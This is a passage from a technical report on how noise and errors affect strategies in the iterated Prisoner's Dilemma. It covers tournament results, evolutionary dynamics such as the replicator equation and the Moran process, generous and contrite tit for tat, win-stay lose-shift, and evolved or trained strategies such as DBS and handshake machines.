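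Generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift were among the 195 strategies, but none reached the top 15 at these low error rates. Of the versions of tit for tat that did, Omega tit for tat, in 11th place, had the most obvious repair mechanism. Like Borufsen's program, it forgives only some opponents. Hutter describes it as cooperating twice when it detects alternating retaliation, but defecting for the rest of the match if the opponent's play looks too random.

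### Advice to be generous, and data that seem to oppose it

Glynatsi and colleagues also measured how strategies' behaviour correlated with their final rank. In the next table, a positive correlation means strategies with more of the behaviour tended to finish lower. The last column comes from the 2020 analysis.

| Behaviour | No errors | Error rates up to 0.1 | Error rates from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
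| Cooperating overall | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cooperating after mutual cooperation | −0.50 | −0.21 | 0.41 |
| Cooperating after only the opponent defected | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Cooperating after mutual defection | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Strategies that cooperated more tended to finish higher in tournaments without errors, but lower in tournaments with error rates up to 0.1. Continuing to cooperate after mutual cooperation looks harmful over the full range of error rates but helpful over the realistic range.

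Generosity corresponds most closely to the third row. It correlates with worse results even without errors, and more strongly with errors. Yet Glynatsi and colleagues advise players to be generous in noisy tournaments.

Part of their case comes from a regression, which estimates how a strategy's placing changes with one behaviour while several others stay the same. The coefficient for cooperating after being defected on is 0.297 without errors and 0.064 with them. A strategy that went from never forgiving to always forgiving would therefore drop about 30 places in a field of 100 without errors, but only about 6 with them. The smaller penalty supports being more generous under noise than without it, but it doesn't show that a typical strategy would rise in the ranking by forgiving more.

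Noise makes generosity look worse by the raw correlation but less harmful by the regression coefficient. This is probably because strategies that forgive a one-sided defection also tend to cooperate in other situations where doing so lowers their scores, and the regression removes part of that effect. Neither measure is conclusive. The regression explains only about 37% of the variation in placings under noise, and it assumes that each extra bit of generosity has the same effect, so it could miss a pattern in which some forgiveness helps and too much hurts.

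The regression gives little support to the advice to cooperate less than average. Lower numbers are better placings, so a negative coefficient on relative cooperation links more cooperation with better placings, but Glynatsi and colleagues read it as a reason to cooperate less. Under noise, the coefficient is −0.073 for cooperation relative to the field's mean and 0.069 for cooperation relative to its median, so the two almost cancel out.

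The winners' behavior is better evidence for generosity. After an opponent's one-sided defection, tournament winners often cooperated about half the time. Some winners of error-free tournaments never cooperated after such a defection, but the noisy tournaments had no similar cluster of winners at a rate of zero. Errors alone would blur that cluster, since at an error rate of 10% even strict tit for tat cooperates after one defection in ten. But errors can't explain rates near one half, so forgiveness must have been part of many winners' strategies.

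The last row of the correlation table may explain how winners could forgive this often even though cooperating goes with worse results. Cooperating after mutual defection has the strongest link with finishing low, and most winners of noisy tournaments rarely did it. Generous tit for tat, by contrast, forgives a defection equally often whether or not it also defected.

A small calculation shows how much the distinction can matter. Suppose half of a player's opponents play tit for tat and half always defect, with standard payoffs, long matches and a 5% error rate. The selective rule below is the memory-one strategy (1, ½, 1, 0), chosen for illustration. It forgives half of all one-sided defections but cooperates after mutual defection only by error.

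| Rule | Score against tit for tat | Score against always defect | Average score | Rounds in which it cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1.10 | 1.68 | 30% |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/3 | 2.69 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 60% |
| Selective rule | 2.61 | 1.03 | 1.82 | 48% |

The selective rule is more likely than generous tit for tat to forgive a one-sided defection, but it cooperates less overall and scores higher. Against tit for tat, its forgiveness quickly ends most runs of retaliation. Against a constant defector, it soon defects too and keeps defecting, because it doesn't forgive after mutual defection. Forgiving lowers its score against that opponent by only 0.07 points a round, compared with 0.30 for generous tit for tat.

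So the advice to be generous can be consistent with the poor results of cooperative strategies. A player gains by forgiving a partner that might return to cooperation, but loses by continuing to cooperate with one that won't. The correlations combine these two kinds of cooperation, and the second has more weight in a field with many exploiters and unresponsive players.

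## Populations evolving under errors

A tournament score is an average over a fixed list of opponents. In an evolving population, the opponents change as selection proceeds, as they did in Wu and Axelrod's ecological simulation. That simulation used only rules that people had written. Most of the studies below draw rules at random or include every rule of a certain complexity, so their results depend less on the choice of entrants.

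### Two models of selection

The replicator equation describes selection in a very large population where anyone may meet anyone. Let xᵢ be the share of players who use rule i, πᵢ that rule's average payoff against the current population, and π̄ the average payoff of all players. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

Suppose 10% of players use tit for tat and 90% always defect, with standard payoffs, very long matches and a 5% error rate. Tit for tat earns 2.25 points a round against itself and 1.10 against a defector, so it averages 1.215. Defectors earn 1.325 against tit for tat and 1.148 against each other, so they average 1.165. The population average is 1.170, so the tit-for-tat share grows at 4.5% per unit of time. As it grows, all players meet tit for tat more often, which changes both strategies' average payoffs. If tit for tat had started below about 5% of the population, defectors would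 have earned more and tit for tat would have died out.

The equation does not require players to die or reproduce. In *The Calculus of Selfishness*, Sigmund (2010) also derives it from imitation, where players occasionally compare themselves with someone else and are more likely to switch rules the further behind they are.

In a finite population, luck matters too. The Moran process models this one replacement at a time:

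1. Each player's payoff π is its average over games with all the other players.
2. Its fitness is 1 − s + sπ, where s is the strength of selection, between 0 and 1.
3. One player, drawn at random with equal chances, gives up its rule.
4. It copies the rule of a player drawn with probability proportional to fitness.

These steps repeat until everyone uses the same rule. In a population of M players, a single mutant with the same fitness as the others takes over with probability 1/M. If its fitness is always r times that of the others, the probability is (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴹ). For a 10% advantage in a population of 100, this probability is about 9%, so a better rule usually dies out by chance the first few times it arises.

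Tit for tat has to reach a certain share of the population before it starts to beat defectors. Sigmund gives a test for rules like this. In a large population under weak selection, a single mutant is more likely to take over than it would be by chance if that share is below one third. The share is about 5% for tit for tat in the example above, but about 46% for generous tit for tat with q = 1/3, because defectors gain so much from its generosity. Selection therefore helps a strict player get started among defectors but works against a generous one.

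### From defectors to tit for tat to generosity

Nowak and Sigmund showed this in a 1992 simulation, which Sigmund describes in the book. Players start with reactive strategies drawn at random from all possible pairs (p, q), play long matches, and imitate those who do better. The rules closest to always defect spread first. Often, a rule close to tit for tat then displaces them, and a more tolerant rule, close to generous tit for tat, finally takes over the population.

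The next table shows why the order matters. It gives the scores per round of a population's residents and of a rare newcomer, under the standard payoffs with a 5% error rate. The newcomer spreads if it outscores the residents.

| Residents | Residents' score | Newcomer: tit for tat | Newcomer: generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | Newcomer: always cooperate | Newcomer: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
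| Always defect | 1.148 | 1.100 | 0.801 | 0.203 | – |
| Tit for tat | 2.250 | – | 2.692 | 2.810 | 1.325 |
| Generous tit for tat | 2.859 | 2.855 | – | 2.856 | 2.451 |
| Always cooperate | 2.948 | 3.035 | 3.006 | – | 4.703 |

Tit for tat comes closest to matching the defectors' scores, so a small cluster of tit-for-tat players, who sometimes meet each other, can get ahead. Once tit for tat has taken over, feuds between its players lower their scores so much that almost any more forgiving rule does better. Sigmund calls tit for tat a "pivot, rather than a target" of adaptation.

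The sequence depends on the initial draw including a rule close enough to tit for tat. Sigmund told Discover magazine that he by no means wanted to suggest that this tendency toward generous cooperation was "the usual thing".

### How much generosity selection allows

Molander's formula for the highest safe generosity takes the smaller of two limits, one of which keeps constant defectors from outscoring generous players. Ignoring errors, a generous player cooperates with a constant defector with probability q, so the defector averages qT + (1 − q)P. This is less than the R that generous players each earn against one another only if q is below (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 under the standard payoffs.

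The other limit is stricter in that game, at 1/3, and follows from Sigmund's analysis of small mutations. Let ρ = p − q measure how strongly the residents respond to what their partner does. In the donation game, an extra act of cooperation costs c and makes the partner's next cooperation more likely by ρ, which is worth bρ. More cooperative mutants can therefore invade when bρ > c, and less cooperative ones when bρ < c. For other payoffs, if the residents always answer cooperation with cooperation (p = 1), more cooperative mutants can invade when ρ > (T − R)/(R − S). Since ρ is then 1 − q, this means q must be below 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

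Selection therefore favours more cooperation below the limit and less above it. Tit for tat, with q = 0, is well below the limit.

In the donation game, every strategy earns the same against a population exactly at the limit, so selection does not remove mutants. Under the standard payoffs, generous tit for tat beats unconditional cooperators in the table above, but by only 0.003 points a round. Chance can easily outweigh such a small difference in a finite population. If unconditional cooperators then become common, defectors can return.

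Sigmund analyzes this cycle in a population of defectors, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players. With errors in both directions, defectors win if tit for tat starts below a threshold. Above the threshold, all three types persist and their shares rise and fall periodically. If players sometimes fail to cooperate but never cooperate by accident, a feud between two tit-for-tat players in a very long game ends in permanent mutual defection, because neither player can restart cooperation by mistake. Cooperation then disappears from the population in the long run.

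### Win-stay, lose-shift and the return of defectors

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, extended the simulations to include mutation and found that win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful. Its first advantage, described earlier, is that two such players return to cooperation two rounds after an accidental defection.

The strategy's second advantage is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against one, it earns T, so it keeps defecting until another error interrupts it. When errors are rare, it defects in about half of the rounds. Under the standard payoffs, it averages about 4 points a round and the unconditional cooperator about 1.5, while win-stay, lose-shift players earn about 3 with each other. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't spread among win-stay, lose-shift players and then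 open the way for defectors, as they can among tit-for-tat players.

Constant defection is a greater threat. Win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperating and defecting against a constant defector, so the defector averages (T + P)/2. Defectors fail to invade if this average is less than R, that is, if 2R > T + P. In the donation game the condition is b > 2c. The standard payoffs don't meet the condition, because 2R and T + P are both 6.

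When the payoffs without errors are equal, errors give the defector a small advantage. At a 1% error rate, it earns about 2.985 points a round, compared with 2.95 for the residents. Pure win-stay, lose-shift is therefore not stable in the game that most tournaments use.

A small change fixes this. If the strategy cooperates after mutual defection only 90% of the time, instead of always, two such players still earn about 2.94 at the same error rate, but a constant defector earns only about 2.88 against them. Selection under the standard payoffs can therefore keep most of this strategy's ability to repair errors, provided it resumes cooperation slightly less often. Similarly, Boerlijst and colleagues found that populations of rules resembling win-stay, lose-shift could persist with T = 5, even though the pure rule was no longer stable.

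Sigmund also calculates what happens when a finite population of 100 players plays the donation game with s = 0.1. Errors are very rare. Mutations are also very rare, so almost everyone uses the same rule at any given time. The table shows the most common rule and its long-run share.

| Rules available | b = 2.5c | b = 4c |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect, tit for tat | Tit for tat, 97% | Tit for tat, 99% |
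| Always defect, tit for tat, always cooperate | Always defect, 64% | Always defect, 66% |
| Always defect, always cooperate, win-stay, lose-shift | Always defect, 80% | Win-stay, lose-shift, 90% |
| All four | Win-stay, lose-shift, 50% | Win-stay, lose-shift, 95% |

Adding unconditional cooperators turns a population dominated by tit for tat into one dominated by defectors. At the lower benefit, adding tit for tat to the other three rules ends the defectors' dominance, though win-stay, lose-shift gains more from this than tit for tat does. Without tit for tat, b > 2c is not enough for win-stay, lose-shift to do well. Against defectors, it wins from more starting points than it loses from (it has the larger basin of attraction) only when b > 3c.

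### Errors as a test of unused responses

So far in this report, errors have mostly made cooperation harder, but they can also protect it. The title result of Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, applies to the game without errors. A pure strategy never randomises, and it is evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant can spread by selection once everyone uses it.

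When players make no errors, some of a strategy's responses are never used. In a population of tit-for-tat players, for example, nobody defects, so an unconditional cooperator behaves and scores exactly as the others do. Selection therefore favors neither strategy, and unconditional cooperators may become common by chance. Defectors who arrive later will then meet fewer players who retaliate.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable when players have a constant chance of making mistakes. Every sequence of moves then happens occasionally, so every response affects the score. A pure strategy can be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence. A modified tit for tat meets this condition, but so does unconditional defection. Mistakes can therefore protect cooperation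 once it exists, but they don't ensure that it evolves.

Noise helps protect a population of contrite tit for tat players by selecting against too much forgiveness. When a contrite player defects by accident, a contrite partner retaliates in the next round and earns T, while an unconditional cooperator would earn only R. The unconditional cooperator therefore earns T − R less each time a partner slips, or about 0.02 points less a round under the standard payoffs with 1% errors. This difference is small, and Sigmund warns that unconditional cooperators can still spread by drift among contrite players and let defectors in.

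*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* also finds that errors in play ("trembles") can stabilise some conditional cooperators, but only if the benefit-to-cost ratio is neither too low nor too high. The upper limit is less surprising given Sigmund's condition bρ > c, since a large benefit makes it easier for more cooperative mutants to invade.

Boerlijst and colleagues tested contrition in simulations that let mutants use both players' standing as well as their moves. They did 100 runs at each of two values of T, keeping the other payoffs standard. Each run started from a population of defectors and had an error rate of 0.1%.

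| Rule, or mixture of similar rules, at the end | Runs with T = 3.5 | Runs with T = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 71 | 79 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 20 | 0 |
| Remorse, which cooperates only when in bad standing or after mutual cooperation | 0 | 21 |
| Weakling, which cooperates only when in bad standing | 9 | 0 |

Contrition also did best in evolving populations, and this time it had to start among defectors. Sigmund notes that contrition can invade defectors as well as tit for tat can. But the simulations probably understate how well generosity would do, because they set at least two thirds of the mutants' response probabilities to almost 0 or 1. They also left out perception errors, which make contrition fail.

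When errors are rare, players also have trouble learning rules by watching others. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider an observer who sees moves but not the rules behind them. If almost every move is cooperation, the population might be playing win-stay, lose-shift; always cooperate; or a third rule that stops cooperating only after mutual defection. The observer can't tell which without watching long enough to see how players respond to errors. If the observer considers the three equally likely, the best reply is win-stay, lose-shift only when b is more than 4.5 times c. When b is lower, the observer should try to exploit the population. The usual models of selection avoid this problem by assuming that players copy rules exactly.

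### Forgiver in the alternating game

*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* examines which rules succeed when players take turns, a setting where win-stay, lose-shift can't repair errors. It includes all 26 strategies that a deterministic machine with one or two states can play. The machine cooperates in one state and defects in the other, and the opponent's last move determines which state comes next.

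Forgiver starts by cooperating and keeps cooperating as long as its opponent does. If the opponent defects, Forgiver defects once and then cooperates again, even if the opponent has defected a second time. Two Forgivers recover from an accidental defection within three rounds.

The study ran the replicator equation from 10,000 random mixtures of the 26 strategies, with matches of 100 rounds and an error rate of 5%. The table shows how often the population settled on each outcome in the donation game with c = 1.

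| Benefit b | Always defect | Grim | Mixture led by Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% |

In the remaining runs, the population settled on a mixture led by a version of Forgiver that starts by defecting. At b = 3, Forgiver made up about 83% of the cooperative mixture. Most of the rest used tit for tat or rules that eventually cooperate unconditionally, and a few played win-stay, lose-shift. The win-stay, lose-shift players are weak overall, but they limit the number of unconditional cooperators by exploiting them.

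The random starting points helped Forgiver because they always included other cooperative players. With the study's payoffs for b = 3, Forgiver would have to make up about 64% of a population in which everyone else always defects before its share started to grow, while tit for tat would need only about 6%. So a generous rule has as much trouble getting started among defectors here as in the simultaneous game.

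In an infinitely long game, a population of Forgivers resists constant defectors if

b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε).

The required benefit is about 2.05 times the cost with 1% errors, 2.3 times with 5%, and 3.6 times with 20%. At b = 2 and 5% errors, the benefit is too low for Forgiver alone, but Forgiver could still lead a cooperative mixture that included tit for tat and Grim. Higher error rates made populations much less likely to reach cooperation, although the cooperative mixtures that did form contained more unconditional cooperators.

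Two-state machines can't represent generous tit for tat, which randomises, or any rule with a longer memory. In *Optimality Under Noise*, Neill (2001) searched longer-memory rules for the noisy alternating game, looking for strategies that cooperate with their own copies, exploit unconditional cooperators and resist constant defectors. None of the familiar short-memory rules did all three, including Firm But Fair. That rule cooperates unless its opponent has just exploited it, so without errors it plays just as Forgiver does. A group of longer-memory rules that Neill calls Firm Pavlov did all three, and also did well in round-robin tournaments and evolutionary contests. Forgiver may therefore succeed partly because its competitors are simple.

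### When errors or mutations become too frequent

In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) let memory-one strategies evolve under the standard payoffs. The 1,024 players occupied a grid, and each played its eight neighbours. Every player began with a one-half chance of cooperating in every situation, and each mutation replaced one of these probabilities with a random number.

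Cooperation evolved when mutations were rare, players lived long, and offspring stayed near their parents. The typical strategy cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, 45% after mutual defection, 32% after it alone had defected, and 23% after the other player alone had defected.

The 23% figure is below the limit of one third for generous tit for tat, but it isn't a precise measure of the generosity that selection favours. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that responses drift when players seldom use them. In a cooperative population, for example, the probability of cooperating after mutual defection drifts until defectors invade and selection acts on it again. Drift pulls averages towards one half, so some of the apparent forgiveness may come from a lack of selection.

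Above a critical mutation rate, the populations evolved to defect. Replacing players more quickly had the same effect. Cooperation survived under a narrower range of conditions when offspring could settle anywhere. Iliopoulos and colleagues explain that frequent mutation and replacement make it harder to predict what an opponent will do, so conditional cooperation is less beneficial. Players who remembered two rounds instead of one could cooperate at higher mutation rates.

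Results about mutation aren't direct evidence about noise, because a mutation changes a player's rule, whereas an error changes only one move. The effect of mutation also may not be general. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), which uses the donation game, reports the opposite effect in its title.

The effect of errors on reactive strategies follows directly from Sigmund's analysis. An error rate of ε reduces a player's responsiveness from p − q to (1 − 2ε)(p − q), so its partner gets less in return for cooperating. The next table shows the most generosity that selection supports in very long games when players always intend to reciprocate cooperation.

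| Error rate | Standard payoffs | Donation game, b = 3c | Donation game, b = 1.5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| 5% | 33% | 63% | 26% |
| 10% | 31% | 58% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 44% | None |
| 30% | None | 17% | None |

"None" means that less cooperative mutants can invade even strict tit for tat. In the donation game, this happens when the error rate exceeds (1 − c/b)/2. Under the standard payoffs, the threshold is 2/7, or about 29%.

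When players make errors, selection can favour forgiveness, but higher error rates don't favour more of it. At error rates of a few percent, selection can support substantial generosity among players who respond only to their partner's last move. Players who also consider their own last move can do better with win-stay, lose-shift if the benefit of cooperation is well over twice its cost. Contrition can succeed at lower benefits too, provided players see each other's moves correctly. These rules all repair occasional errors without rewarding steady defection.

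## Strategies trained by evolutionary search with and without noise

Evolutionary search repeats mutation and selection, as an evolving population does, but scores every candidate against a fixed list of opponents. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran such searches with and without errors, then entered the resulting strategies in tournaments of both kinds. They used the same forms of strategy each time, so their results come close to a controlled test of how errors during training affect the strategies.

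The paper's title is misleading by today's usage. The paper uses an evolutionary algorithm and particle-swarm search, which both test complete strategies and concentrate on those that score well. Neither method follows a gradient, so both can jump straight to a generous rule, as mutation can.

### How the search works

Harper and colleagues trained three forms of strategy both with 5% errors and without any.

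| Form | Information it uses | What the search sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Gambler", a lookup table of probabilities | The opponent's first two moves and both players' last two | A probability of cooperating for each of 64 combinations |
| 16-state machine | Its current state and the opponent's last move | The next state and next move for each of 32 combinations |
| Small neural network | 17 inputs, including both players' last two moves and running totals of cooperation and defection | The weights of a network with five hidden units |

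They also trained ordinary lookup tables, which always make the same move in a given situation. For every form except the Gambler, the search went as follows:

1. Each of 40 candidates plays every opponent in a training pool many times, and its score is its average payoff.
2. The 10 best candidates survive.
3. New candidates, each combining parts of two high scorers, bring the number back to 40. Axelrod-Dojo's *Genetic Algorithm*, part of the training software's documentation, calls this crossover.
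4. Parts of the new candidates change at random, at a mutation rate of 10%.

By default, the search repeats this for 500 generations. For the Gambler, the search uses a swarm of candidate tables that move toward the best ones found so far.

The candidates never play one another, so this is neither an evolving population nor self-play. Harper and colleagues ran each tournament 50,000 times, using 176 strategies from Axelrod-Python, standard payoffs and matches of 200 rounds. Many of these strategies had also been in the training pool. The scores therefore measure how well a strategy does against familiar opponents, and are weaker evidence of how it would do against unfamiliar ones.

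### What training with errors gained and cost

The table gives average points per round, with each strategy's place among the 176.

| Form | Errors in training | Tournament without errors | Tournament with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 2.912 (7th) | 2.410 (4th) |
| Neural network | 5% | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |
| 16-state machine | None | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
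| 16-state machine | 5% | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| Gambler | None | 2.938 (4th) | Below about 2.34 (not in top 15) |
| Gambler | 5% | Below about 2.84 (not in top 15) | 2.371 (11th) |

In noisy matches, training with errors raised the network's score by 0.124 points a round and the machine's by 0.140. In matches without noise, it lowered their scores by 0.048 and 0.033. If some matches had 5% errors and the rest had none, training with errors would raise the network's average score once about 28% of its matches were noisy, and the machine's once about 19% were.

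The Gambler is a partial counterexample. Training with noise helped it in noisy play, since the version trained without noise missed the top 15. But it finished behind four strategies trained without noise, and it lost about 0.1 points a round or more in error-free play.

Harper and colleagues suspect that lookup tables are badly suited to noise. The same two recent moves might be a probe, an apology or a retaliation, and errors make these harder to tell apart. The ordinary lookup table that won the error-free tournament also dropped out of the top 15 under noise. These tables also rely on the opponent's first two moves for the whole match. At a 5% error rate, noise flips at least one of those moves in about one match in ten, and the table never corrects the mistake. However, the Gambler also differed from the other two forms in its search method, so its form may not be the only reason it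 did worse.

Repeating the tournaments 50,000 times removes luck in play but not in training. Harper and colleagues entered only one strategy for each form and training condition, and a repeat search might have found a better or worse one. Still, the five strategies trained without errors that reached the noisy top 15 scored between 2.365 and 2.410, and the noise-trained network and machine scored more than 0.1 above the best of them. Glynatsi and colleagues later found two noise-trained strategies close behind the leader in tournaments with randomly drawn entrants and low error rates.

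An independent experiment also found that training with noise helps, but only in later generations. Ashlock, Kim and Ashlock (2009), in *Fingerprint Analysis of the Noisy Prisoner's Dilemma Using a Finite-State Representation*, evolved state machines at three noise levels for 6,400 generations. They then ran tournaments in which a third of the players came from each noise level and no two came from the same evolutionary line. The machines evolved without noise had the best average rank in early generations but the worst in later ones, when noise during training gave what Ashlock and colleagues call a "commanding competitive advantage".

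Their explanation is that noise exposes more of a machine's rules to selection, as mistakes do in an evolving population. This may also explain the slow start, because a search that has to get more responses right could take longer.

### Are the noise-trained strategies more forgiving?

A strategy outscores its opponent by defecting more often than it does, so the number of matches each strategy won gives a rough indication of its generosity. In the noisy tournament, the network trained without errors outscored about 138 of its 175 opponents, while the noise-trained network outscored only 75. The machine trained without errors outscored 103, and the noise-trained machine outscored 89. The noise-trained strategies therefore cooperated more relative to their opponents, which is what Bendor and colleagues meant by generosity. They could have done so by forgiving more defections or by provoking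 less retaliation.

Harper and colleagues published diagrams of both 16-state machines, but neither machine has a single level of generosity, because its response to a defection depends on its current state.

Memory-one rules are easier to interpret. A particle-swarm search without errors produced the rule (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which forgives about half of the opponent's one-sided defections, so forgiveness can emerge without errors in training. The opponents may have had the same effect as errors, since the library includes players such as Naive Prober, which plays tit for tat but sometimes defects unprovoked. Forgiving these defections raises a player's score for the same reason as forgiving accidental ones.

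This rule is nonetheless bad at repairing mistakes with its own copies. Suppose one copy defects by accident. Its partner forgives with probability 0.52, but the rule always defects again after a successful defection, so the copy that slipped keeps defecting until its partner does too. They then return to mutual cooperation only if both cooperate in the same round, which has a probability of 0.12², or about 1.5%. Without further errors, repairing the slip takes about 100 rounds on average, half the length of a tournament match. The rule came tenth in the error-free tournament and missed the top 15 in the noisy one.

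Some harsh strategies also did well under noise. Spiteful Tit For Tat plays tit for tat until its opponent defects twice in a row, then defects for the rest of the match. It came ninth with 2.383 points a round, two places above the noise-trained Gambler, and outscored about 155 of its 175 opponents. Tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and five versions of generous tit for tat, with generosity from 10% to 90%, also competed, but none made the top 15.

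The trained strategies seem to forgive some opponents and not others. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) measured how 204 strategies behaved in error-free matches of 2,000 rounds. They looked for extortion, in which a player keeps its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of its opponent's. The highest scorers, which had been trained to maximise payoff, cooperated with one another but came close to extorting many of the weaker strategies. Players that tried to extort everyone scored poorly. One of them beat its opponents in 85% of matches but averaged only 1.82 points a round, while the overall leader won 23% of its matches and averaged 2.94.

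### How DBS tells accidents from intentions

The winner of Harper and colleagues' noisy tournament was a hand-designed strategy, Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), with 2.573 points a round. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau built it to judge whether a defection was an accident. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. DBS starts by assuming that its opponent plays tit for tat. This gives a predicted move for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.
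2. If the opponent's move contradicts a prediction, DBS keeps the prediction for the time being and counts the contradiction.
3. If contradictions persist, DBS drops the prediction and estimates the opponent's probability of cooperating in that situation, giving recent rounds more weight. Once the opponent responds consistently again, DBS adopts a new firm prediction.
4. DBS searches several moves ahead for the play that would earn it the most if its current model is right.

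Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat and defects by accident. DBS's model still predicts that the opponent will return cooperation, so cooperating scores best and the two players avoid a cycle of retaliation. If DBS defects by accident, its model predicts one retaliation, and cooperating in response again scores best. DBS therefore acts generously after the other player's mistake and contritely after its own, although its design includes neither principle. Against a constant defector, the model's predictions of cooperation keep failing. The model soon predicts that cooperation will earn nothing, and DBS defects.

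Au and Nau argue against the alternative of averaging the opponent's past behaviour so that occasional errors have little effect, because errors sometimes come close together. At a 10% error rate, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of errors in two consecutive rounds at least once, and a 16% chance of errors in three. Such a cluster can shift a recent average enough to end cooperation. DBS waits for more evidence, so it retaliates late when an opponent really has changed, but they consider this a minor drawback because mutual defection is hard to escape.

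Hutter's careful version of tit for tat keeps only a count of unreturned cooperation. DBS tracks what the opponent does in each situation, so it can also detect that a defection was retaliation for its own defection.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in a 2005 competition with 165 programs and a 10% error rate. Seven finished in the top ten, and the best came third. Au and Nau (2006) report in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* that tit for two tats came 30th and tit for tat 33rd. The two programs ahead of DBS were masters, each with a team of "slave" programs that cooperated with it while it defected. Both teams had a lower average score, counting master and slaves together, than any version of DBS.

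DBS depends on opponents that behave predictably, because it can't recognise an exception until it has found a rule in their behaviour. Harper and colleagues report that DBS took six times as long to run as the noise-trained machine and, at its default settings, didn't win with 1% errors. Without errors it came 12th, behind eleven trained strategies. In *Symbolic noise detection in the noisy iterated chicken game*, Au, Kraus and Nau (2007) separated the accident detector from the rest of DBS so that it can be added to any existing strategy.

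### Training for something other than payoff

All the trained strategies so far were optimised for their own average payoff. The next table gives the probabilities of cooperating for the memory-one rules that searches found for this objective and two others. The rules come from Harper and colleagues and from *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017).

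| What the search maximised | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, with probabilities allowed | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average payoff, with fixed responses only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin over the opponent | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of taking over a population (typical result) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

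Forgiveness appears only in the first row. When a rule could only always forgive or never forgive a one-sided defection, the search produced one that never forgave, even though it was maximising the same payoff. A trained rule's generosity can therefore depend on what its form allows as well as on the objective.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) trained agents to maximise both their own payoff and their advantage over opponents, and found a reciprocal rule based on the previous two rounds.

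Knight and colleagues also trained three state machines to take over populations. Copies of a candidate filled half of a small population, and copies of one opposing strategy filled the other half. The candidate's score was how often its copies took over in the Moran process, averaged over 150 opposing strategies.

Two of the machines, trained without errors, evolved a secret handshake. One of them cooperates twice and then defects. If its opponent does the same, the two cooperate from then on, but it ends up defecting against almost all other opponents. The early defection lowers its payoff against other strategies, which would often have cooperated with it. But it lowers their payoff too, and a takeover depends on scoring more than they do. When half the population consists of its copies, cooperating only with them is a good way to do that.

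The handshake mainly protects an established population. In a population of 14, a lone newcomer replaced 13 copies of this machine only 0.3% of the time on average, compared with 7% for a newcomer with no advantage. Strategies trained on payoff were better at invading. A single copy of the 16-state machine trained without errors took over the population 21% of the time, the highest rate, but it wasn't among the 16 best at resisting invasion.

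Errors threaten this kind of recognition because two copies complete the three-move handshake only if all six moves go right. That happens 94% of the time with a 1% error rate, but only 74% of the time with a 5% error rate. Knight and colleagues warn that handshakes may be brittle under noise, but add that a designer can build in error correction. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) showed that team members could still recognise one another by a prearranged opening when moves sometimes went wrong.

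The third machine trained with 1% errors and developed no handshake. The errors may not be the reason, because it also had half as many states as the other two and trained in a smaller population. Glynatsi (2017), in *Representing Evolved Sophisticated strategies using Tikz*, lists all its transitions, so we can work out how it reacts when a partner defects once by mistake after both have been cooperating. Each cell in the next table gives the partner's move, then the machine's.

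| Partner | Round of the error | 1 later | 2 later | 3 later | 4 later | 5 later | 6 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | D C | C C | C D | C C | C D | C C | C D |
| Tit for tat | D C | C C | C D | D C | C D | D D | D D |
| A copy of the machine | D C | C C | C D | C C | D D | D D | C C |

The machine doesn't retaliate immediately after the mistake, but defects two rounds after it. An unconditional cooperator doesn't respond, so the machine keeps defecting every other round. Tit for tat retaliates, and the machine then defects for the rest of the match. A copy of the machine also doesn't retaliate immediately against the delayed defection, and after two rounds of mutual defection both return to cooperation.

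So this machine can recover from an accident when it plays a copy of itself, but the same accident against tit for tat leads to permanent conflict, because one of the machine's states has no way out. In *Understanding Sink State Formation*, Pipes (2022) compared ways of training state machines for this game and found that evolutionary methods produced such inescapable states more often than reinforcement learning in most scenarios. Some of the harshness of evolved machines may therefore come from the search method, and agents that learn from reward may be less prone to it.

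## Q-learning agents that play with errors

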